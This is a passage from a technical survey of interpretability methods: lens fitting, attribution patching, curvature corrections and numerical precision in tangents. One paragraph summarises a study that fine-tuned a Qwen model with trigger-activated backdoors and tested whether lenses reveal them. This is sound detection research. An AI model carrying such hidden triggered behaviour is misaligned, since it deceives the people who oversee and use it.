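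A split-half check, which needs no formula, fits a lens on each of two random halves of the prompts and compares the two tangents, or the token rankings, for the directions of interest. Each half has half the data, so the difference between the two tangents is typically twice the error of the full fit. The cosine similarity between the halves should be about 0.94 when the full fit has a relative error of 17%, and about 0.34 when the relative error is 99%. The check can't detect errors that both halves share, such as those from systematic rounding or from a corpus of only encyclopedia articles.

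Published evidence of convergence is more limited than this. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts and scored the resulting lenses on tasks. Their results show that the readings become stable, but don't measure the accuracy of any one tangent. Wang and Reid tracked how far the running average moved as they added prompts. By the end, the relative shift was about 0.005 for one of the Qwen lenses and at most 0.016 for the Huginn lenses. The shift necessarily shrinks as prompts accumulate, so a small value doesn't show that the average is accurate. If each step added a single prompt, the standard error would be $\sqrt n$ times the typical shift. For 1,000 prompts, a shift of 0.005 would mean an error of about 16% in the matrix as a whole, and 0.016 would mean about 50%. Much of that error would be in incoherent directions.

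Two other figures don't measure sampling error, though they can look as if they do. Wang and Reid fitted lenses at different repetitions of Huginn's block, and lenses at matching distances from their targets had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. They used the same 1,000 prompts for every lens, so the agreement reflects the shared weights. *Silent Dissent* reports that its version of the fitting code matches the reference code to $10^{-8}$ on a shared model, which confirms that the code is correct.

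### Separate Jacobians for different contexts

If an average mixes contexts that behave differently, one remedy is to group similar contexts and average within each group. In the agreement example, two groups would give Jacobians of +1 and −1, each correct for its own prompts. However, each group has fewer prompts than the full sample, so its average is less precise. With eight groups of equal size, each standard error grows by a factor of about 2.8 unless the Jacobians vary less within a group than they do overall.

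Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens uses groups of this kind. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters by similarity and computes an averaged Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster $i$. It then combines them into a single matrix:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

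Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ on questions with a known intermediate step, so that the lens shows that step. For example, the lens should show the heart when the question is about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also change the rules of the backward pass through normalisation and gated MLPs to keep noise from building up.

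The result is still one matrix for all contexts, so it can't return +1 for one prompt and −1 for another. The method selects which contexts to count but doesn't adapt to the context at hand. $J_\ell^{++}h$ may identify concepts more reliably, but the fitted weights and altered backward pass mean it is no longer an average first-order effect, so its values can't be used to estimate how much a push would change the output.

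Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours, such as talking about whales, that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They then decoded the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights into tokens, using the logit lens, the ordinary Jacobian lens and the J++-lens. In all 12 settings, the J++-lens ranked a word naming the behaviour higher than the logit lens did, and in 11 it put such a word in the top ten. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the median rank over layers in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the rank combined over all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

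That pattern suggests that an ordinary average contains shared noise that filtering can remove. The experiment doesn't show that clustering removed it, since the J++-lens also used labelled tasks and a different backward pass. In one of the 12 settings, a control model without the backdoor ranked the same words equally high. All the results come from one model with a single training run per backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

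## When the tangent fails to predict a finite change

Even a Jacobian computed on the right prompt is exact only for very small steps, while patching, steering and ablation move the activation a finite distance. In the two-dimensional example, with readout $m(h)=4\tanh(h_1)+h_2$ and activation $(1,0)$, the tangents are 1.68 for the first axis and 1.00 for the second. A step of length one raises the readout by 0.81 along the first axis and by 1.00 along the second. The tangents are exact, but ranking the two directions by them gives the wrong order for any step longer than about 0.69.

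The curvature error is the difference between the finite effect and the exact tangent's prediction. Here it is −0.87 for the first axis and zero for the second.

### The Taylor expansion of a finite effect

Let $\varphi(t)=m(h+t\delta)$ be the readout a fraction $t$ of the way along the displacement $\delta$. The finite effect is $\varphi(1)-\varphi(0)$, and integration by parts gives

$$\Delta = \varphi'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\varphi''(t)\,dt.$$

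The first term is the attribution score, $u^\top J\delta$. The integral is the curvature error, which adds up the changes in slope along the path. Early changes count more because they affect more of the path.

To estimate the integral from a single point, we replace $\varphi''(t)$ by its value at the start, $\delta^\top H\delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the readout's second derivatives with respect to the activation. This gives

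$$\Delta = u^\top J\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the remainder. Doubling a small step doubles the tangent term, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the remainder by about eight.

Zhang and Wang bound the remainder by assuming that the Hessian changes at a limited rate along the path. If its change after a fraction $t$ is at most $L\,t\lVert\delta\rVert$, then

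$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le L\lVert\delta\rVert^3\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac16 L\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

For a unit step along the first axis, the tangent term is 1.68, the curvature term is −1.28 and the remainder is 0.41, for a total of 0.81.

### The reliability score and the curvature correction

Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the curvature term relative to the tangent estimate:

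$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|u^\top J\delta|}.$$

In the example, the score is $1.28/1.68\approx0.76$. The actual relative error is lower, at 0.52, because the remainder offsets part of the curvature term. A score near 1 means that the omitted curvature term is about as large as the tangent estimate, so even the estimate's sign may be wrong. When the tangent estimate is close to zero, the score becomes very large, and the absolute size of the curvature term is more informative.

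The product $H\delta$ is a Jacobian-vector product in which the function being differentiated is the gradient. Zhang and Wang compute it with two backward passes, the first to obtain the gradient $g$ and the second to differentiate the scalar $g\cdot\delta$. On three models, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

Adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the tangent estimate gives 0.40 for the first axis. This is half the true effect, but it ranks the two axes correctly. The correction can also make an estimate worse. For a step of length two, the true effect is 0.93, the tangent predicts 3.36, and the corrected estimate is −1.76.

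The multi-step version divides the displacement into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\nabla m(h_k)\cdot\tfrac{\delta}{K} + \tfrac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(h_k)\,\delta\Big],\qquad h_k = h+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta.$$

Each of the $K$ parts has a remainder smaller by a factor of $K^3$, so the bound on the total error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

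| Estimate for a unit step along the first axis | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 1.68 | +0.87 |
| One curvature correction | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Two half-steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Four quarter-steps | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Actual effect | 0.81 | – |

Each doubling of the number of steps divides the error by a little more than four, as the bound suggests.

Integrated gradients, an older method, follows the same path without second derivatives. It averages the gradient at several points along the path and takes the dot product of that average with $\delta$. With one gradient at the middle of each half, it gives 0.79 in this example. That takes two backward passes, compared with four for the two half-steps above, so second derivatives do not always justify the extra computation.

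### Where curvature comes from

Differentiating the tangent rules a second time shows how each operation contributes. If $g_k$ is an operation after the cut, $\dot x_k$ the tangent of its input and $\lambda_k$ the cotangent at its output, then

$$\delta^\top H\delta = \sum_k \lambda_k^\top\, g_k''[\dot x_k,\dot x_k],$$

where $g_k''[\dot x_k,\dot x_k]$ is the operation's second derivative along the tangent. Linear layers and residual additions contribute nothing. A nonlinear operation contributes only if the push reaches it and the readout is sensitive to its output.

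**Saturated softmax.** Suppose a head attends to one of two positions with probability 0.999, and the readout is that probability. A patch lowers that position's score by 10. The tangent predicts a fall of 0.01 because the softmax is almost flat there, but the probability falls by 0.96. The reliability score of 5 correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the corrected estimate is still a fall of only 0.06.

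In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that this failure hides many important queries and keys. They recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then use the gradient for everything after it. In the example, this recovers the full fall of 0.96. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

**Normalisation.** Suppose the residual stream vector $(10,0)$ is scaled to unit length, which is what RMSNorm does up to constant factors. A push of 10 along the second axis raises the second coordinate of the result from 0 to 0.71, but the tangent predicts 1. An opposite push lowers it by the same amount, and this symmetry makes the curvature at the starting point zero. The reliability score is therefore 0, and a single second-order correction changes nothing. Two half-steps, each with its own correction, give 0.75. A low score doesn't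 guarantee that the tangent is accurate, because the score omits the terms beyond second order.

**Cancelling paths.** A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. When these effects nearly cancel, a modest error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the tangent overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low.

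Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes the scores, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute values. If one layer out of 32 carries the indirect effect in the example, the score rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. That may be enough to put the component on a shortlist, but it isn't an accurate estimate of 0.10 and doesn't show the effect's sign. GradDrop also needs one backward pass per layer.

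The tangent can miss a change entirely when a push switches on a ReLU. A ReLU with input −0.5 outputs zero, and adding 1 to the input raises the output to 0.5. The slope and curvature at the starting point are both zero, so no correction computed there can help. Taking five equal steps and recomputing the slope at the start of each gives an estimate of 0.4, because only the last two steps start beyond the kink. With $K$ steps, the error at a kink shrinks only as $1/K$, because the smoothness assumption fails there.

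Expert routing makes a finite change even harder to predict. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, so a tiny push can replace one MLP with another and make the output jump. Gradients describe the response within the chosen experts, so adding them up along a path misses the jump, which only an intervention would measure. Zhang and Wang tested only models without expert routing, so their results don't measure this error.

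### Layers that counteract earlier layers

Cancellation between paths seems routine in many models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write opposing vectors. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

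To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution $a$. They gave the next layer an input with $\alpha a$ added, for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. The opposition grew almost linearly with $\alpha$. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one.

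They then used the Jacobian of the next layer's contribution to find which directions that layer opposes. For a unit direction $v$, $v^\top Jv$ gives the layer's response along $v$. A value of −1 means the layer completely cancels a small push along $v$. They looked at the 50 directions with the largest shares of $a$, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Their values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer erased some parts of the previous layer's contribution and strengthened others. For pairs of layers without the effect, the values clustered around zero.

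This analysis relies on the Jacobian predicting the changes that real perturbations cause. Patrawala and colleagues tested this on 46 Jacobians from layers that showed the effect. They compared $J\alpha a$ with the actual change in the next layer's output. For $|\alpha|<0.1$, the error was about 5% of the actual change.

That is good accuracy for one layer and a small step, but it is weak evidence of accuracy over a whole suffix. The importance of an error also depends on how much of the push a layer cancels. If a layer cancels 95% of a push, a 5% error in its response is nearly as large as the 5% of the push that remains.

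The opposition also weakened when $\alpha$ rose above 2. A tangent computed without the push extrapolates as if the next layer kept cancelling the same share, so it would underestimate the effect of strong steering along such a direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large strengths partly because it has to exceed what the next layer can correct, though they didn't test steering.

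### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to later layers rather than to the patched component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence comes from MLP neurons patched just before the activation function. Across three model families, the readout's second derivative with respect to the neuron was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's second derivative, $\phi''$, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using $\tfrac12\phi''\delta^2$ as the correction gave an error above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

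This comparison doesn't isolate the local contribution. In the sum over operations, the activation function contributes $\lambda\,\phi''\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the gradient of the readout at the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang's local correction omits $\lambda$, which varies in size and sign across neurons, so a low correlation would be unsurprising even if all the curvature were local.

Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect as patching it just after, because the layers downstream receive the same value. But on Pythia-2.8B, Kramár and colleagues found that the median error of the tangent estimate was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. The activation function therefore seems to cause most of the error for these neurons. They chose to patch neurons after the function for this reason, since doing so avoids that error without changing the effect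 being estimated.

The argument is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which is computed after its softmax, so any curvature must come from later operations.

### Tests of the curvature correction

Zhang and Wang tested their corrections on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. There were three kinds of task:

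- **Names.** The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps a name.
- **Years.** The model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", where XX is a number and the answer should be larger.
- **Facts.** The model completes a factual statement.

For years and facts, a random token replaced the third token of the prompt. The readout was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

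| Model and task | Tangent | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

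One correction reduced the error in every setting except Pythia-410M on names, where it overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error below the tangent's in that setting too. The improvement was much smaller on facts, where five steps still left an error of nearly half the range on Llama.

Zhang and Wang also report that, for the median component, one correction reduced errors by 72% to 90% among attention heads and by 56% to 67% among neurons before the activation function. The median error for heads was only 4% to 7% before the correction, so the largest percentage gains came where the tangent was already accurate.

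Curvature probably doesn't account for all of the remaining error. Both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Gemma facts they differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and both are still about 40% away from the measured effects. On Pythia names, the error of integrated gradients was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Rounding could contribute to the error that more steps don't remove, and so could a mismatch between the intervention being measured and the one being differentiated.

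Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from Hessian-vector products at three points on each path, then checked whether the remainder stayed within the cubic bound $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. It did for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated $L$ was more than ten times as large as in the middle layers. Three points along one direction can only underestimate $L$, so the computed bound isn't guaranteed to hold, and the failures don't contradict the theorem.

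On Pythia-410M, a reliability score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score worked much better outside the quarter of components with the smallest displacements or effects. In each of the other three quarters, a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one at least 97% of the time.

Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. On GPT-2 names, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with a reported 28% of the computation. However, the score already contains $\delta^\top H\delta$, so anyone who has computed it for every component can correct them all without extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding where to use multi-step corrections or actual interventions.

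Researchers often look for a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour, by ranking components and keeping the top ones. On the GPT-2 names task, the tangent recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and one correction recovered all 20. The tangent missed a head in the fifth layer that detects repeated tokens. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but the tangent estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a user would have known to check it.

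On GPT-2 years, the tangent identified 70.1% of the top five heads on average, compared with 72.5% for one correction and 83.2% for five steps. The overall rankings barely changed. On Gemma facts, for example, the rank correlation with the true effects rose from 0.719 to 0.734. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ranking components near the cutoff for inclusion more accurately.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether the selected circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour. The five-step version beat ordinary gradients and a form of integrated gradients on both measures in five of six settings.

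### The cost of an isolated correction

A curvature correction for one component requires a Hessian-vector product with only that component's displacement. If one product covers all the components at once, the result for component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

The sum on the right describes interactions between components patched together, which are not part of the effect of patching component $i$ alone. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reduces these terms by giving each displacement a random sign and averaging several products, but some noise remains.

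This affects the claim that the correction scales to large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, and report that one curvature correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They attribute the difference to covering all heads in one product, which brings in the interaction terms. Per head, a five-step correction takes the same number of backward passes as ten-point integrated gradients.

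Running the actual intervention takes one forward pass through the suffix, which is less computation than a single Hessian-vector product, and it has no curvature error. Second derivatives therefore save computation only when one product is used for many components.

### Comparison with other remedies

Several methods repair a particular part of the tangent:

- **AtP\***, the method of Kramár and colleagues, combines the exact softmax for queries and keys with GradDrop.
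- **Integrated gradients** handles any smooth nonlinearity along the path, but isolated effects need a separate path for each component.
- **Relevance patching** replaces gradients with propagation coefficients that follow different rules for each kind of layer.
- **GIM** changes how gradients pass back through softmax and normalisation, to account for interactions between attention scores.

On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured the tangent's error as 4.4% for attention heads and 35.2% for neurons before the activation function. The corresponding errors were 2.9% and 33.8% for AtP\*, 2.6% and 31.4% for GIM, and 1.0% and 11.7% for one curvature correction.

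The comparison puts AtP\* at a disadvantage because its softmax correction applies to queries and keys, while Zhang and Wang patched head outputs and neurons. They also wrote their own implementation, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues. AtP\* is still sensible for queries and keys, where a single curvature correction can fail badly on a saturated softmax.

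GIM did worse than the plain tangent on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 settings. It was designed to find the connections in a circuit rather than to estimate each head's effect. Zhang and Wang didn't test relevance patching, so we don't yet know how its accuracy compares with that of the curvature correction.

With equal compute, five-step corrections and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and five-step corrections did better on the other two. Neither method has a clear advantage when there is enough compute to run either one.

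The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues replaces second derivatives with a few actual interventions. On each prompt, they patch a small sample of components and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. The correction works when errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign.

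With 256 interventions per layer on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer, the method's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of patching only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. The method was also more accurate than curvature corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

Curvature errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging many scores may not remove them. On factual completion with two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues measured each head's average error on earlier prompts and added this correction to the head's average score on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head's error mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large.

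## Numerical error in the computed tangent

Even where curvature is not a problem, a computed tangent contains rounding errors. These are often negligible, but they can become as large as the tangent when a calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number has a significand, which holds its leading binary digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. Rounding a value to the nearest available number changes it by at most a fixed fraction of its size. This fraction, called the unit roundoff, depends only on the length of the significand. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) lists the unit roundoff for the common formats. The last column of the table gives the gap between neighbouring numbers in the range from 16 to 32, where logits often lie.

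| Format | Total bits | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 16 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| float32 | 32 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Bfloat16 is the standard format for training large models. It covers the same range as float32, up to about 10³⁸, but has less than three decimal digits of precision. Float16 is more precise but overflows to infinity above 65,504. To save time, some GPUs use a shortened format, TF32, inside float32 matrix multiplications, so a program that stores everything in float32 may still multiply matrices with only the precision of float16.

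Suppose a push raises a logit from 20.01 to 20.04. In bfloat16 both values round to 20, so a finite difference shows no effect. If the same push raises the logit from 20.05 to 20.08, the values round to 20 and 20.125, and the measured effect is 0.125, about four times too large. Converting the logits to float32 afterwards doesn't help, because rounding has already removed the digits. Rounding can also remove the push itself. The next bfloat16 number above 8 is 8.0625, so adding 0.02 to an activation entry of 8 leaves it at 8.

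Forward mode avoids this problem because it stores the tangent as a separate number. For example, a logit of 20 might have a tangent of 0.03. bfloat16 stores that tangent to within 0.0001, regardless of the logit's size.

Each step still adds a rounding error to the tangent. In a suffix of 32 layers, attention and MLPs add to the residual stream's tangent 64 times. A typical bfloat16 rounding error is about 0.2%, so if the errors are independent, they accumulate to roughly $\sqrt{64}\times0.2\%\approx1.6\%$. In float32 the same estimate gives less than one part in a million. Both figures assume that no operation magnifies earlier errors.

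### The best step for a finite difference

Erramilli gives a bound that shows how to balance curvature against rounding in a finite difference. Take a unit direction and a step $\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the largest curvature of the readout near the activation, $\tau$ the largest error in the measured change of the readout, and $\nu$ any sampling error that doesn't depend on the step. The error in the estimated tangent is then at most

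$$\frac{L\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu.$$

The first term is the curvature error, at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$, divided by $\varepsilon$. The second is the output error after the same division. Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives $L/2=\tau/\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\varepsilon^\star = \sqrt{2\tau/L}, \qquad \text{smallest bound} = \sqrt{2L\tau} + \nu.$$

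With $L=1$ and no sampling error, the best step and the smallest bound on the tangent error are equal. Both are about 0.14 for an output error of 0.01 and about 0.0014 for an output error of 10⁻⁶, so reducing the output error 10,000-fold reduces the bound only 100-fold. A step ten times too large or too small raises the bound about fivefold.

Rounding can change a bfloat16 logit near 20 by up to 0.0625 in each of the two runs, so $\tau$ is 0.125. The best step size is then 0.5, and the error bound is also 0.5, which is too large to be useful for a tangent of 0.3. This estimate includes only the rounding of the final logits, and rounding in earlier layers adds more error.

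The readout $4\tanh(h_1)+h_2$ shows both errors. Its exact tangent along the first axis at $(1,0)$ is 1.680. The table compares finite differences computed from exact outputs with those computed from outputs rounded to bfloat16.

| Step | Estimate from exact outputs | Estimate from bfloat16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| 0.006 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
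| 0.003 | 1.68 | 0 |

With exact outputs, the estimate keeps improving as the step shrinks. With bfloat16 outputs, it stops improving at a step of about 0.1 and then becomes erratic, because the readout can only change by multiples of 1/64 here. The estimates at 0.1 and 0.01 agree only by coincidence, since most of the error comes from curvature at 0.1 and from rounding at 0.01. Agreement between estimates at two step sizes is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

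A central difference is less sensitive to output error because the curvature term cancels between the two sides. The next term, from the third derivative, shrinks with the square of the step. If the third derivative is at most 1, an output error of 0.01 gives a best step of about 0.25 and an error bound of about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the one-sided difference.

Erramilli also recommends measuring the original and the pushed activation on the same prompts, so that shared variation cancels before the division by $\varepsilon$. Rounding errors cancel less reliably because the push can move a value across a rounding boundary.

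### Cancellation in the attention tangent

Exact differentiation rules also involve subtractions. The attention rule subtracts the average score tangent from each score tangent, so adding the same number to all of them should have no effect. With rounding, however, adding that number can erase the response.

In the earlier example, two positions have probability 0.5 each and values 1 and 3. If their score tangents are 301 and 300 instead of 1 and 0, they still differ by 1, so the exact output tangent is still −0.5.

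Bfloat16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. The score tangent of 301 is halfway between 300 and 302, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 300. Both score tangents are now 300, so their differences from the average are zero. The computed output tangent is therefore zero, even though rounding changed only one score tangent, by a third of a percent. If the score tangents had been 303 and 300, the 303 would have rounded to 304, and the computed output tangent would have been a third too large.

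The relative error of a difference $a-b$ can be $(|a|+|b|)/|a-b|$ times the relative error of the inputs. For $a=301$ and $b=300$, this factor is 601. Rounding the inputs to float32 would give a relative error of at most about 0.00004 in the difference, which is harmless.

The score tangents share a large part when the keys lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Each key is then a large common vector plus a small individual one. The dot product of the query's change with the common vector adds the same large amount to every score tangent.

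One fix is to subtract the shared part before rounding, because bfloat16 represents the remaining 0.5 and −0.5 exactly. Another is to keep the score tangents in float32. The same error can occur in a fused kernel, which computes the output tangent from running sums. In this example, the kernel subtracts 601 from 600.5. Float32 sums preserve the difference of −0.5, but in bfloat16 both sums round to 600, so the computed difference is 0.

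RMSNorm has a similar weakness when the tangent is nearly parallel to the residual stream vector, because its rule then subtracts nearly all of the tangent. Cancellation and unstable normalisation can occur inside a model without making the program fail, as Chen notes, so the error can't be recognised from the attribution's value alone.

### Attention gradients in bfloat16

The best measurements of such an error concern gradients, not tangents. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* describes a 450-million-parameter transformer trained with FlashAttention-3 in bfloat16. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold and the loss rose, without any overflow or invalid numbers.

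To find the cause, the researchers froze the model and recomputed the backward pass through attention in float32 for two of its 24 layers, keeping the forward pass bit-for-bit identical. The gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100, so almost all of it had been numerical error from those two layers.

Part of the error came from the forward pass, where the kernel merges two softmax operations into a single rounded one. After the researchers fixed this, training was stable, but the query gradients in the affected layers were still badly wrong. Compared with a float64 calculation on the same inputs, the median error was 219% of the gradient's length for queries and 13% for keys.

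The remaining error comes from rounding the score gradients to bfloat16 in the backward pass. To compute the gradient for a query, the backward pass multiplies each key by its score gradient and sums the products. In exact arithmetic, a query's score gradients sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key does not change the query gradient. After rounding, their sum is small but nonzero, which adds an error to the query gradient proportional to that sum times the mean key.

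The paper gives an example with four keys. The exact score gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, which sum to zero. Bfloat16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029. All four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and attention scales the query gradient by 1/8, so the gradient's first coordinate comes out as −24 instead of zero.

With two keys, the false term can be as large as

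$$2\times2^{-8}\times\frac{\text{length of the mean key}}{\text{distance between the keys}}$$

relative to the true gradient. If the mean key is 100 times as long as the distance between the keys, the error can reach 78%. Adding up the products in float32 doesn't help, because the rounding happens before the multiplication. The proposed correction restores the zero sum after rounding. It reduced the median errors to 0.34% and 0.37%, and each training step took 4.7% longer.

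Attribution patching uses gradients of this kind, so the same error could affect the scores it produces. The error's size in a released language model is uncertain, because these figures come from one small model in which training with faulty gradients had driven the two layers into an extreme state. The typical attention score in those layers was above 40,000, compared with less than 10 in the same model trained with accurate gradients. The other 22 layers had moderate scores.

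The study didn't measure tangents, but the same argument applies to them. The probability tangents of a row also sum to zero, and forward mode multiplies them by the value vectors. If a kernel rounds them to bfloat16 before multiplying, their sum is no longer exactly zero, and the output tangent gains an error proportional to the mean value vector. A tangent kernel should keep the probability tangents in float32 until after the multiplication, or correct their sum.

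### Precision choices for tangents and Jacobians

Tangents can also overflow. In *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation*, Mathew, Kumara and colleagues (2026) trained image generators that need only one or two steps to turn noise into a picture. The training target contains the derivative of the network's output along a path from image to noise, which takes one Jacobian-vector product to compute. In float16, the plain input tangent overflows near both ends of the path, so they follow earlier work and multiply it by $\cos t\,\sin t$, where $t$ is the position on the path, running from 0 to $\pi/2$.

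Because the Jacobian-vector product is linear, scaling the input tangent multiplies the output tangent by the same factor. The training target already contains $\cos t\,\sin t$ times the derivative, so this scaling does not need to be undone. For an attribution, one can multiply the direction by a power of two, which adds no rounding error, and divide the result by the same number. Scaling up also helps when tangents are tiny, since float16 rounds anything far below 10⁻⁷ to zero.

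Mathew and colleagues also used ordinary attention instead of a fused kernel. The code they built on included a warning that the fused version had not been verified to produce identical results. Their image quality matched published results on the smaller of two datasets but fell short on the larger one, a gap they attribute mainly to other causes. They didn't measure how accurate the tangents were, so their work is evidence of sensible practice but can't be used to estimate the size of the error.

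In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) used tangents and gradients to study small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. They used power iteration to find the direction in which a small change grows most. The networks normally run in bfloat16, but Krishna and colleagues computed the derivatives in float32, with TF32 switched off and ordinary attention in place of fused attention. These settings are a good default for attribution.

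Computing the tangents in float32 leaves a small mismatch, because the derivatives describe the float32 network while the states came from a bfloat16 run. The mismatch is hard to avoid because a readout rounded to bfloat16 changes in jumps, so strictly speaking its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The relevant tangent is that of the smooth function the rounded readout approximates.

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of one Mamba-370M layer in float32 and float64, and plotted how quickly the corresponding perturbations would decay if the layer were applied repeatedly. The two distributions overlapped closely except at the slowest decay rates, where there were few eigenvalues to compare. The slowest rates were near 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to an eigenvalue magnitude about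 10⁻⁸ below 1. Float32 numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so only float64 can resolve such a rate.

The overlap suggests that float32 is accurate enough for the overall distribution of eigenvalues. It says less about individual tangents, because different Jacobians can have the same eigenvalues. Chae himself gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 0\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}$$

as an example. Both eigenvalues are $a$ whatever the value of $b$, but a push along the first axis has the tangent $(a,b)$. A rounding error in $b$ would change the tangent and leave the eigenvalues the same.

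### Lens readings and behaviour at low precision

Quantisation reduces the precision of a model's weights so that the model fits in memory. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects Jacobian-lens readings by comparing six models with weights in bfloat16, in 8-bit integers and in 4-bit integers, which allow only 16 levels. For each prompt, they took the lens's 100 highest-scoring tokens at every layer, just before the model's reply, and counted the words related to danger or refusal. Their score is the probability that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording.

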